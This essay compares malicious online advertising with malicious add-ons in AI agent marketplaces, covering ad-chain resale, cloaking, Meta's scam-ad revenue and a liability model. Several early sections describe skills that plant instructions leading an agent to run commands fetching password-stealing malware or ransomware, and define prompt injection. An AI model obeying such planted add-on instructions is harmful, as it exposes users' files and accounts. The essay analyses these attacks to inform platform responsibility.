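# Platform liability lessons from malicious advertising for marketplaces of AI agents and plugins

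## Ad networks, agent marketplaces and who is responsible for what

In the last week of December 2013, an advertisement on Yahoo's pages infected the computers of people who had not clicked on it. Senator John McCain told a Senate hearing that independent security firms estimated about 27,000 machines were infected (Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Online Advertising and Hidden Hazards to Consumer Security and Data Privacy*, 2014). In early 2026, the most-downloaded extension on ClawHub, a public catalogue for an AI agent called OpenClaw, was a "Twitter" skill that came with setup instructions. In *From magic to malware*, Meller (2026) found that those instructions led to a program that steals passwords and browser sessions.

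In both cases, a company or project ran a market that let strangers reach the public, and a stranger used it to do harm. How much of that harm should the operator have to pay for, and what should it have to check beforehand? The online advertising industry has dealt with these questions for about two decades. Operators of marketplaces for AI agents have much less experience. An AI agent is software in which an AI model takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to complete a task.

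McCain told the hearing that the criminals tend to belong to professional groups, often overseas, and that a victim has "essentially no chance" of getting money back from them. The losses therefore fall on the victim and the firms in between. In 2014 the victim bore nearly all of them, although McCain considered the victim the party least able to take precautions.

### The advertising chain

Gurley and Allen (2026) describe the parties to an online ad in *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*. They wrote for the Integrity Institute, a think tank of people who have worked on platform safety, and interviewed seven former platform staff on behalf of Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

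An advertiser sets up a campaign on a buying platform, called a demand-side platform, and targets the ad by age, location, interests or an uploaded list of email addresses. When a reader opens a web page, the website's supply-side platform, a company that sells ad space for websites, offers the empty slot for sale. An ad exchange auctions the slot while the page loads, and the winner's ad appears.

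A website that relies on open display advertising controls little beyond its own pages and its choice of supply-side platform. Other companies choose the exchange, the buying platforms and the advertisers, possibly with lower standards than the website would like. According to McCain, one ad routinely passes through five or six companies, which makes it easier for each of them to disclaim responsibility. In June 2012 an infected banner for luxury watches reached 300,000 visitors to Major League Baseball's website, and afterwards it was unclear which company had delivered the malware.

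In a closed ad system, or walled garden, one company decides who may advertise, what they may show, which users see it and how the auction runs, as Meta does on Facebook. Google, Facebook and Amazon, the largest walled gardens, took 78% of the world's digital ad revenue in 2022, according to a figure that Gurley and Allen cite. The operator sees the advertiser's account, the ad and users' reactions, and can use all of this to catch fraud. Outsiders see very little, so the operator is hard to audit.

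A platform that controls every ad may still police them unevenly. Users can pay to "boost" an ordinary post to a wider audience, and Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that the team that polices ads is not always responsible for boosted posts. These paid posts may skip the automated checks that ads go through and be left out of the public ad library.

### Malvertising and scam ads

Malvertising is the use of paid online ads to deliver malware or send people to malicious pages. A scam ad, such as one for a fake investment fund, defrauds people with or without malware. Gurley and Allen distinguish between the two, which is useful because they require different checks. A reviewer can look for malvertising by loading the ad on a test computer and watching for malware. That test is of little use against a scam ad, which may contain only an ordinary picture and an ordinary link, so somebody has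 to judge whether the ad's promise is false.

In open display advertising, responsibility for malvertising is hard to assign because each firm involved saw only part of the transaction. A closed platform that carries a scam ad deals with the advertiser, takes the payment and receives the complaints, so it cannot plead ignorance as easily.

Agent marketplaces need both halves of this record, because a single entry can combine deception with infection. The Twitter skill was a page of text that named a "required dependency" and gave links for installing it. Those links led to a page designed to get the agent to run a command that fetched the malware. A scanner that looked only for malicious code inside the skill would probably have found none.

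### Skills, plugins and tool servers

"Add-on" here means any third-party skill, plugin, tool server or agent that a marketplace lists. These types differ in what they can access on a user's machine.

A skill is a set of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill at startup. If a skill looks relevant to the task, the agent reads its main file, then any further files it needs. Anthropic's example is a PDF skill with separate instructions for filling in forms and a small program that extracts the form fields. The agent can run this program without reading it first.

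A skill gets its access from the agent that runs it, so the amount varies widely. According to the notes on Anthropic's documentation in jc-aiwiki's *Agent Skills overview*, a skill run through Anthropic's API has no network access, while the same skill in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has as much network access as any other program on the computer. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill could direct the model to leak data, and recommends installing skills only from trusted sources.

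*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with older kinds of extension. Browser extensions get moderate vetting and run inside a sandbox, which limits what they can access, while skills get minimal vetting and run code without that limit, and the agent decides when to use them. Liu and colleagues call the result a "consent gap", because the user approves the skill once, as a whole, and it can then read files, download code and open network connections without asking again. Their example is a skill, built by researchers as a demonstration, that offered to make GIF images and could silently download ransomware.

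A tool server is a program that offers functions to an agent, such as searching a database or sending a message, usually through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server can run either on the user's computer or as a remote service. A local server inherits the user's permissions, as a community guide by cloudstreet-dev explains, so it can read the user's files and any passwords stored in the system's settings. A remote server can access only what the agent sends it and the accounts the user has connected, but its author can change how it behaves at any time, without the user installing anything.

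In current usage, a plugin is a package. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* defines it as something people install in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that can contain skills, a tool server or both. A plugin can access everything that its parts can access.

A skill does not have to use MCP. It can tell the agent to run a command directly, or include its own script, and so bypass the structured interface where the agent can ask for consent to tool calls. Meller calls the belief that MCP makes skills safer a dangerous misconception.

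### Who does what in an agent marketplace

The add-on author lists the add-on. The marketplace operator runs the catalogue where people or agents get it. The agent developer writes the software that loads it and decides when that software must stop and ask the user. The AI model provider supplies the model that reads the add-on's text and chooses what to do about it. OpenClaw, for instance, can run on models from several companies. The user's files and accounts are at stake.

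| Function | Advertising | Agent marketplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the ad or add-on | Advertiser | Add-on author |
| Runs the market | Buying platform, ad exchange, supply-side platform | Marketplace operator |
| Brings it to the person | Website | Agent developer |
| Reads it and decides whether to act | Reader | AI model, supplied by the model provider |
| Suffers the loss | Reader | User |

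The roles match only loosely. An agent developer does part of a website's job, by choosing which catalogues the agent can draw on, and part of a web browser's, by limiting what outside code can touch. The fourth row has no good precedent, because a scam ad has to fool the person who will lose the money, whereas a malicious add-on may only have to manipulate the model acting for that person.

Agent marketplaces also come in open and closed forms. OpenAI runs the catalogue for ChatGPT and Codex, develops both products and supplies the models, so its position is roughly similar to Meta's in advertising. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company verifies the author's identity, scans each submission and passes it to a review team.

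Elsewhere, responsibility is divided among several organisations. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, introduces a common package format that representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed together. The format specifies how to bundle skills and tool servers but leaves distribution, permissions and proof of the author's identity to others. Kirschner acknowledges that no single organisation owns the whole arrangement. The MCP Registry, a public catalogue of tool servers, checks that whoever lists a server under a name owns the matching web domain or GitHub account. It leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to the marketplaces that copy its listings. Under its *Moderation policy*, the registry removes malware but not servers with security vulnerabilities.

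Dividing the work this way let ad companies blame one another, and an add-on can pass through the same arrangement while each party assumes another has scanned it. There may still be good reasons for the division, since a small registry can hardly inspect every program it lists.

### From ChatGPT plugins to today's catalogues

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023). Each plugin connected the chatbot to an outside company's web service and was not a package in the current sense. The first came from twelve developers, including Expedia, Slack and Wolfram, and OpenAI invited more from a waiting list. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* shows that the company already knew the main dangers. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and carry out prompt injection, which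 means planting instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them instead of the user's. OpenAI has since withdrawn those plugins. It opened its GPT Store, a catalogue of customised chatbots, in January 2024.

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 (Agentic AI Wiki, *MCP*). In December 2025 it contributed the protocol to a neutral body under the Linux Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). That same month Anthropic published its skill format as an open standard, so that skills written for one company's agent, including malicious skills, could work in another's.

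Catalogues grew quickly after that. Liu and colleagues found that by December 2025 two community sites together held 42,447 skills, gathered from public code repositories without mandatory security review. ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700 within weeks in early 2026, and the security company Koi counted 824 malicious ones by mid-February in *ClawHavoc*.

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside apps in December 2025, subject to review (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* lists the arrival of plugins for Codex in March 2026 and, in June, a setting that let ChatGPT users choose whether connected apps must ask permission always, before making changes, or only before making important changes. The company later merged the app and plugin catalogues into one plugin directory (Alpic, *In ChatGPT-Codex merge, OpenAI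 combines apps and plugins, all based on MCP*).

Add-ons for AI systems gained much more access to users' computers between 2023 and 2026. A 2023 plugin answered a chatbot's requests through a web service, whereas a 2026 skill on a community site, where anyone could publish, could run commands on the user's own computer.

### Four rules for who pays

Lawmakers and courts can shift a loss from the person who suffered it to a company that played some part in it. Four ways of doing this recur in arguments about platforms.

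Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. American product law treats manufacturing defects this way. If a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the bottler owes the injured customer compensation even if its inspections were as good as any other bottler's.

Under negligence, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. A supermarket is liable to a customer who slips on a puddle it left in the aisle all afternoon, but generally not to one who slips seconds after another shopper drops a jar. A court therefore needs some idea of what counts as reasonable care, and McCain complained in 2014 that online advertising had no meaningful security standards to measure anyone against.

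Notice-based liability starts when the company learns of the problem, typically because someone complains. Under American copyright law, for example, a site that hosts users' videos does not owe damages for a pirated film if it removes the film promptly after a proper complaint from the owner and meets some other conditions. This rule suits harms that build up slowly, but it does less to protect the first people who load an infected ad, because their computers are compromised before anyone has reason to complain.

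A safe harbour is a legal provision that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. McCain and Senator John Kerry had proposed one in a privacy bill, for companies that took effective steps to protect consumers' security and privacy. The copyright rule is also a safe harbour, whose main condition is prompt removal, so these categories overlap. Both are liability shields, laws that protect a platform from claims over what third parties post, sell or advertise on it. Some shields have hardly any conditions. How much a safe harbour helps users depends on its conditions. One that required only a virus scan of each listed file would probably have protected ClawHub's operator from claims over the Twitter skill.

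## How malicious ads travel through auctions and past review

In June 2011, freeonlinegames.com was one of the 2,500 most visited websites in the world. Its home page had an ad slot with a short piece of code, called an ad tag, that made each reader's browser request an ad from Google's ad services. DoubleClick, Google's ad exchange, passed the slot to an outside ad network, adsloader.com. Attackers had set up that network and given it a name one letter longer than a legitimate ad company's.

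In *Knowing Your Enemy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012) traced a malicious ad campaign that they found on 65 web pages between June and August. Visitors saw an ordinary picture ad, but an invisible frame behind it sent their browsers to a second site and then to a third, which ran a fake virus scan and offered malware as the fix.

DoubleClick was reselling the slot. In a resale, an ad network buys a slot as an advertiser would and then auctions it as a website would, often to other networks that may resell it too. Networks routinely do this to earn more from each slot. But reselling separates the companies that know something about an ad from those that could refuse it, as the table shows for a typical sale on the open market.

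| Step | Who knows the advertiser | Who can inspect the ad | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser opens an account and submits an ad | Buying platform | Buying platform, in the version submitted | Buying platform |
| Page loads and the supply-side platform offers the slot | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Website, by choosing its partners and limiting what ads can do on the page |
| Exchange auctions the slot | Exchange sees which buying platform bids, but often not the customer behind the bid | Exchange, if it scans what bidders send | Exchange or supply-side platform |
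| Winning network sells the slot again | Last network in the chain | Last network in the chain | Each reseller, by refusing doubtful buyers |
| Browser fetches the ad | Nobody new | Browser, and any scanner the website has added | Browser, or the website's scanner |

A careful buying platform may reject a bad advertiser, but the attacker needs only one platform that accepts them. In the 2011 case, the attackers avoided this screening by running the last network in the chain, which let them send the ad straight to the reader's browser without submitting it to Google or the website.

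### How often resale was involved

Li and colleagues used a program to visit the home pages of 90,000 leading websites every three days, from late June to the end of September 2011, and record every address the browser went to. Malware scanners from Google and Microsoft flagged 286 of the pages. The malicious ads on them took 938 distinct routes, and 64% of those routes crossed more than one ad network. DoubleClick appeared on 101 routes but connected directly to a malicious site on only eight.

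Malicious ads more often got in through resale, though about a third of their routes crossed just one network. Their routes averaged about eight stops, compared with fewer than four for ad routes in general. Resale explains only part of that difference, because attackers also add their own relay sites. The study probably undercounts malicious ads, since its program never clicked on an ad and so missed any attack that requires a click.

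Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues (2014) compared ad networks in *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue*. They collected 673,596 different ads over three months, ran each ad's code in an emulated browser, checked its web addresses against 49 blacklists and scanned any software it offered with 51 antivirus products. About 1% of the ads were malicious. The sample deliberately included pages with a history of malicious behavior, so this figure is not an estimate for the whole web.

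At some networks, more than a third of the ads were malicious, while at others the researchers detected none. Most of the bad networks were small, but one supplied almost 3% of all the ads collected and a significant part of the malicious ones.

Slots that showed harmless ads had been auctioned up to 15 times, and those that showed malicious ads up to 30 times. Only 2% of the malicious ads came from slots that had been through more than 15 auctions, and some came straight from the first network. In the long chains, well-known networks took part in the early auctions, but the last ones typically involved only networks that Zarras and colleagues had caught serving malicious ads. Some of these networks bought and sold the same slot several times. The researchers suggest that slots reach disreputable exchanges after larger ones have failed to fill them.

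A website could therefore sell its space to a reputable exchange and, after several resales, show an ad from a network it would never have dealt with. Keeping to popular sites did not protect readers, because the 10,000 most popular websites carried 82% of the malicious ads in the study, roughly in line with their 77% share of all ads.

### Why scanning missed the ads

The big ad companies checked ads for malware. Alex Stamos, then Yahoo's head of information security, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in May 2014 that Yahoo inspected every ad when it was new and regularly afterwards. George Salem of Google testified that his company scanned billions of ads a day and had disabled more than 350 million in 2013. Even so, in February 2014 an ad on YouTube infected viewers with a program designed to break into their bank accounts. Craig Spiezle of the non-profit Online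 Trust Alliance put the total for 2013 at 209,000 incidents and 12.4 billion malicious impressions (an impression is one showing of one ad).

Part of the explanation is cloaking, which means showing reviewers harmless content and targets something else. The fake virus scan of 2011 used cloaking at every stage. The attackers' ad network sent each internet address to the trap only once, so a reviewer who came back found nothing. The relay site did nothing harmful to visitors from cloud-computing services, where a scanner might well be running. The last site attacked only one outdated browser.

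Attackers could also use the ad industry's own targeting tools to avoid scans. McCain told the hearing that a criminal who knew which cities the scanning facilities were in could aim the ad elsewhere. Public holidays helped attackers too, because ad companies would have the fewest security staff at work. Police who raided a Russian group found calendars with American public holidays marked.

A second weakness was that advertisers could change an ad after it passed review. Ad companies often left the image or video on the advertiser's own server to avoid the cost of delivering all those files. The advertiser could then replace an approved ad with malware, and the ad company often found out only after readers had received it. McCain called the resulting quality control "purely reactive".

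Repeated scanning shortens the time a replacement ad can do damage, but the scanner has to be quick. In Li and colleagues' data, a malicious web address stayed active for about three days on average, while a campaign could last for months by moving between addresses. The 2011 campaign used at least 24 ad networks, 16 relay sites and 84 fake virus scanners. Google's list of dangerous sites included 4 of the relays, 11 of the fake scanners and none of the ad networks.

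Li and colleagues then built a detector, MadTracer, that examined an ad's route rather than its content. It took three neighbouring sites on the route at a time and checked, among other things, how often each appeared elsewhere, whether it was a known ad company and how long its domain registration ran. An attacker can disguise an ad fairly easily, but making a newly registered address look like an established DoubleClick partner is harder. MadTracer found 15 times as many malicious routes as the Google and Microsoft scanners combined, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

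At that rate, a company that checks a billion ads a day could have a million false alarms for people to review, although many would concern the same few routes. Still, the researchers gathered their data from outside the industry with twelve virtual computers, so the large ad companies could very likely have done something similar.

### Who answered for the attacks

The subcommittee concluded that the industry's self-regulation was not doing enough to keep consumers safe. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had brought cases against online advertising companies, but each was about a specific false statement, not a failure to meet a general standard of security. An ad company that made no promises about malware therefore faced little risk of a case from the agency.

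After the attack on Yahoo's own pages, Stamos said that the company had removed the malware, investigated how it had passed Yahoo's controls and fixed the weaknesses. He also pointed out that the malware affected only Windows computers with out-of-date versions of Java, a browser plug-in with a history of security problems. Up-to-date software would have stopped this particular attack, so the maker of the plug-in and the user were also among the many parties who might have prevented the harm.

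Even the number of victims is in doubt. McCain gave a figure of 27,000 infected computers, which Spiezle described as 9% of 300,000 impressions. Zarras and colleagues, citing the security company Fox-IT, report 27,000 infections an hour in an attack that lasted days. If the hourly figure is right, the attack was far larger than the senators assumed.

The pattern continued after the hearing. In a campaign called Master134, attackers redirected visitors from hijacked websites through several ad firms to pages that attacked their browsers. TechTarget's *Inside 'Master134'* connects eight ad firms with the campaign. The firms denied wrongdoing, and many said they had suspended the accounts responsible as soon as they heard about the problem, but none would name the customers involved. A security executive told TechTarget that such firms "don't want to know" where their traffic comes from. More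 than six months after the security company Check Point exposed the campaign, its researchers saw no sign of change at one of the firms, and the attackers had moved their traffic to other networks.

Not all of this is due to negligence. Tamer Hassan, co-founder of the anti-fraud company White Ops, told TechTarget that criminals had registered real companies as ad networks solely to commit fraud, much as the attackers of 2011 had done with adsloader.com. An honest exchange that deals with such a network is also deceived, at least the first time.

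Zarras and colleagues proposed temporarily barring any ad network caught delivering malicious ads from resale auctions. One advantage is that nobody would need to prove what the network knew. But exchanges that sell to one another would all have to enforce the ban, and any exchange that ignored it could pick up the banned network's business.

### Limiting what an ad can do on the page

A website that cannot tell which ads are dangerous can still restrict all of them. Ads usually load inside a frame, a small page within the page, and browsers let a website "sandbox" that frame, which prevents the ad from, for example, sending the whole page to another address. Zarras and colleagues found that none of the websites they visited used this setting.

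The ad industry had reason to hesitate, because a full sandbox also disables functions that ordinary ads need, such as measuring whether anyone saw them. Its compromise, SafeFrame, keeps some of the restrictions. In February 2021 the research firm Adalytics checked the 10,000 most popular websites and found Google display ads on the landing pages of 1,325. On 70.6% of those sites, at least some of the ads had neither SafeFrame nor a sandbox. The true share may be higher, because Adalytics counted a frame as sandboxed even if the website had switched every permission back on. The check covered only Google's ads on a single date, but it suggests that most large websites were still leaving out a free precaution years after researchers had pointed to it.

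Sandboxing does less against the malicious ads of 2025, because many of them persuade the reader to install malware rather than attack the browser. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora, for instance, attackers ran ads that offered early access to an invitation-only version, but the download was malware. A sandbox has nothing to block here, because the reader clicks on the ad and opens the file willingly.

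### Files that name the sellers

The ad industry responded to the opacity of the chain mainly by publishing lists. With ads.txt, a website posts a file naming the companies allowed to sell its ad space. This shows advertisers which sellers are authorised, according to IAB Tech Lab (2017), which writes technical standards for the industry. In 2019 IAB Tech Lab added sellers.json, in which an ad platform lists the sellers it represents, and a record that travels with each offer of a slot and names every company that has handled it. Li and colleagues could observe much of the chain from the browser in 2011, but where companies' servers now pass offers directly to one another, tracing the chain requires a record of this kind.

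Websites have widely adopted ads.txt. PPC Land's *DemandChain Object* cites a survey of 2,054 European news publishers that found the file on at least 73% of the sites it sampled. A buyer can now check whether a company offering ad space on a newspaper's site has the right to sell it, and how many intermediaries the offer has passed through.

Files such as sellers.json identify the sellers of ad space, so they don't identify malvertisers, who are buyers. The files protect advertisers from paying for counterfeit space, and their design follows advertisers' interests. Google, for example, gave priority in its sellers.json file to the resellers that buyers had asked about. A publisher that looks up who bought its ad slot sees the name of a buying platform and often cannot find out which of the platform's customers placed the ad.

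Malvertisers took advantage of this by returning through another buying platform, under a new account, when one caught them. Index Exchange's *Combatting Malvertising with Buyers.json and DemandChain* describes the pursuit as a goose chase that everyone involved in delivering ads has been through at some point. In 2021 IAB Tech Lab published matching standards for buyers, consisting of a file called buyers.json and a record that lists everyone involved in paying for an ad. In an announcement carried by IAB Europe, Amit Shetty of IAB Tech Lab called the lack of information about buyers "a critical problem" for sellers who want to keep ads free of malware.

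The file has a recommended field for the date a buyer's account began, because malvertisers' accounts tend to be short-lived. A second feature attaches the buyer's identifier to the ad itself, so a website employee who spots a bad ad can see where it came from without access to the auction records. Both would have been useful against the campaigns Li and colleagues studied.

Few companies have adopted the buyers' standards. According to PPC Land, the first version was still current in September 2026, more than five years after its release. No part of the record is digitally signed, so a dishonest intermediary can falsify it, and the file lets a buyer remain confidential. PubMatic, a supply-side platform, considers it legitimate to keep client lists private and prefers to reveal a buyer's name only to the parties to a particular bid. That would probably be enough to block a known offender,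 but outside researchers would have nothing to examine.

The industry has also put more pressure on sellers than on buyers, perhaps because buyers bring the money. Its standard contract terms require sellers to list intermediaries in these files and let advertisers withhold payment if they don't. No comparable term requires buyers to publish anything.

### Does the platform make the difference?

The most recent large measurement is Confiant's *Malvertising & Ad Quality Index* (2026). Confiant sells ad security, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the danger is serious and that filtering works. In 2025 it monitored more than a trillion ad impressions on tens of thousands of well-known websites and apps, and judged one in 133 to be dangerous or highly disruptive. At that rate, someone who sees 100 ads a day would see about five of these a week.

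This figure cannot be compared with the 1% from 2014 to show a trend, because Zarras and colleagues counted distinct ads, whereas Confiant counts impressions and includes ads that are merely a serious nuisance. Confiant reports that security violations reached their highest rate so far in 2025, but it also began counting more kinds of threat that year. It says the security rates are still comparable with earlier ones, which is hard to understand unless it recalculated the earlier years too.

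Among 13 supply-side platforms that together handle most of the world's automated ad sales, the highest rate of security violations was 300 times the lowest. Confiant attributes the gap to how strictly each platform filters its buyers and how fast it reacts, since the same kinds of threat reached all of them. It also acknowledges that no participant sees an ad's entire path. If so, this limited visibility affects all 13 platforms and cannot by itself explain why their violation rates differ so much.

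The number deserves less weight because it compares only the best and worst platforms, leaving out the eleven in between, and such a ratio becomes enormous when the best rate is close to zero. For example, if the best platform let through one bad ad in 300,000, the worst would let through one in 1,000. The platforms may also serve different countries and kinds of website, and in Confiant's own data, violation rates differ a good deal by country and browser. Platforms that use a service like Confiant's to remove bad ads before delivery would also look better in its measurements.

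Other evidence in the index is more persuasive. Confiant held the attacker constant by following campaigns that each ran on several platforms at once, and found that some platforms reacted quickly while others let the ads run much longer. Confiant also reports that one platform cut its violations in the second half of 2025 while another's rose sharply. Zarras and colleagues, who had no product to sell, found similarly wide differences between ad networks in 2014.

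A platform's own decisions probably explain much of its readers' exposure to malicious ads, although the 300-fold figure is not a measure of how much. Opacity is also partly the platform's choice, because the platform decides how many resellers to admit and whether to accept bids from customers it cannot identify.

Total harm might not fall by the same proportion if the worst platform copied the best. Confiant observes that attackers move to wherever they meet the least resistance, and the people behind Master134 did so after Check Point exposed them. One strict platform therefore mainly protects its own readers, while a minimum standard for all platforms would protect more people because attackers would have fewer places to go.

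## What platforms earn from bad ads and when they choose to remove them

A platform that screens advertisers strictly loses some advertising revenue. Platforms seldom disclose how much they earn from fraudulent advertisers, or how sure they must be before banning one, and most of the public evidence comes from a single company. In November and December 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta. The Pulitzer Prizes honoured the series and carry the stories in full on their website. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" of how the company deals with fraud.

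### Meta's revenue and its limits on enforcement

In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that ads for scams, illegal casinos, and banned goods such as medical products would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had since lowered the number, but declined to give the new one. In early 2026 Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, told an advertising conference that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of 2024 revenue. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads 'might' have accounted for* (2026) puts that at $5 billion to $7 billion.

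Amin's figure is close to a separate staff estimate in the documents that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads, meaning those with clear signs of fraud. Staff also estimated that Meta showed users 15 billion of these ads a day, which works out to about an eighth of a cent per showing. Stone responded to the findings that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million of the ads so far in 2025. The dispute over the 10.1% is largely about how to count doubtful ads and banned goods, because even by Meta's own account scams brought in several billion dollars a year.

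Meta's automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if that estimate was at least 95%. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more to win an ad auction, a surcharge that staff called a "penalty bid".

Meta also tolerated repeat offences. A small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down. Big advertisers run more ads, so they would collect more strikes than small ones even if they broke the rules at the same rate, which may explain part of the gap. Reuters reports no specific reply from Meta on the strike limits or the 95% threshold.

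The wording of the rules also mattered. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, the company's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. They wrote that the rest, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers also could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. That is roughly 4% of what Meta earned from higher-risk scam ads in six months. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, although the manager in charge had told staff that "we have specific revenue guardrails". If the team did treat it as a limit, it could have reached a point where it was unable to ban even advertisers it was certain were fraudulent. Legitimate ads blocked by mistake also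 counted towards the total, which gave the team another reason for caution.

Meta planned to shrink this income gradually. It aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Staff worried that a sudden drop could disrupt the company's business projections.

### Banned ads from China

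China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram at home but lets Chinese companies use them to advertise to people abroad. In 2024 these advertisers paid Meta more than $18 billion, about 11% of its revenue. Meta's staff calculated that about 19% of that money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

In China, Meta sold most of its ads through 11 large agencies, which could share their accounts with smaller agencies that found the actual clients. This resembled the resale chain of an open ad exchange, although Meta runs a walled garden and should know its advertisers better than an exchange does. Meta also gave the large agencies' ads special protection. When its systems flagged one, the ad stayed up until an employee reviewed it, which could take days or never happen.

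Horwitz tested this by telling several smaller agencies that he wanted to run banned ads. He paid each $30 or less to set up an account, and advertised returns of 10% a week. More than 20,000 people saw the ads. Meta then took down its public directory of partner agencies and said it was reviewing the programme.

In the second half of 2024, a special anti-fraud team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese revenue. At 2024 sales, the difference was worth about $1.8 billion a year. Late that year, Meta asked the team to pause its work after what one document called a "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta then disbanded the team, and by the middle of 2025 banned ads were back up to about 16% of Chinese revenue. Stone said that the company had always intended the team to be temporary. He also said that Zuckerberg had not ordered it disbanded and had told staff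 to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China.

Fraudsters might have adapted, and the 9% might not have lasted. Still, the episode is better evidence than a comparison between platforms, because enforcement changed while the company and the market stayed the same. Meta halved the share within months, so technical difficulty does not explain why it had been at 19%.

In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in the previous month. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind them, a colleague said it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the monthly total. Meta told Reuters that these numbers were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

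### A rule for when removal pays

A simple model shows when a platform that cares only about its own income would ban a suspect. The dollar amounts are illustrative and do not come from Meta.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R | What the platform would lose in revenue by removing the advertiser | $100 |
| H | Harm to users if the advertiser is a fraudster | $1,000 |
| s | Liability share: the fraction of H that the platform ends up paying | about 10.5% |
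| B | Value to everyone, including the platform, if the advertiser is honest | $150 |
| p | Probability that the advertiser is a fraudster | varies |

If the platform keeps the advertiser, it earns R whether the advertiser is honest or not. With probability p it also has to pay its share of the harm, sH. Removal is therefore worthwhile for the platform only if psH is greater than R, which means

p > R/(sH).

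For society, keeping the advertiser brings a benefit of B with probability 1 − p and a harm of H with probability p. Society does better with removal if pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means

p > B/(B + H).

In the example, removing an advertiser benefits society if the chance that it is a fraudster exceeds about 13% (150/1,150). A platform with a liability share of 10.5% pays $105 of the $1,000 harm, so it removes an advertiser only if that chance exceeds about 95% (100/105). If its share were below 10%, it would keep even a proven fraudster, because the $100 in revenue would exceed its part of the harm.

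If an advertiser has a 50% chance of being a fraudster, the expected harm is $500 and the expected benefit is $75, so society would be better off without the advertiser. But the platform expects to earn $100 and pay $52.50, so it keeps the advertiser.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) reaches a similar result in a fuller model, where a platform charges firms for access to users and can spend money on detecting harmful ones. In the model, the platform profits from blocking a harmful firm only if it expects to owe more in damages for that firm than the firm pays for access. If harmful firms could pay for all the harm they cause, Hua and Spier would not hold the platform liable, because the firms' own liability would deter them, but that liability would not deter scammers whom nobody can find or sue.

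Nobody has measured how much harm a typical fraudulent advertiser does, so the 10.5% is not an estimate of Meta's true share. If the harm were $2,000, the same 95% threshold would imply a share of about 5%. But it is fairly safe to assume that H is larger than R, since a scammer who stays in business takes more from victims than the ads cost.

Meta's expectations suggest a low share. Its staff anticipated fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads. They also calculated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. They concluded that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. If fines had been Meta's only cost, Meta would have had no reason under the rule to ban these advertisers. It did ban many of them, so it must have had other reasons.

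The pressure also varied by country. According to a November 2024 document, Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation, and the company concentrated its efforts where it feared regulators would act soon. Stone denied that this was company policy. Such a policy would follow from the rule, because s is higher where a regulator is about to impose penalties. In Taiwan, regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit there, and Meta complied.

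The possible penalties have grown since then. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced that it had provisionally found that Meta failed to protect users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If it confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Meta's 2025 revenue was above $200 billion (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026), so the maximum fine is more than $12 billion. Meta rejected the finding and said it had taken down 159 million ads in the past year.

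A fine of that size would far exceed what Meta's staff expected in 2024, but it would change the decision about a particular advertiser only if removing that advertiser reduced the fine. Making Meta pay users' losses would have a more direct effect. Its staff estimated that such rules, if adopted in Europe and Britain, could cost the company up to $9.3 billion. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands has sued Meta, citing the Reuters reporting, and Rhode Island has also sued, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026).

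### Charging suspected scammers more

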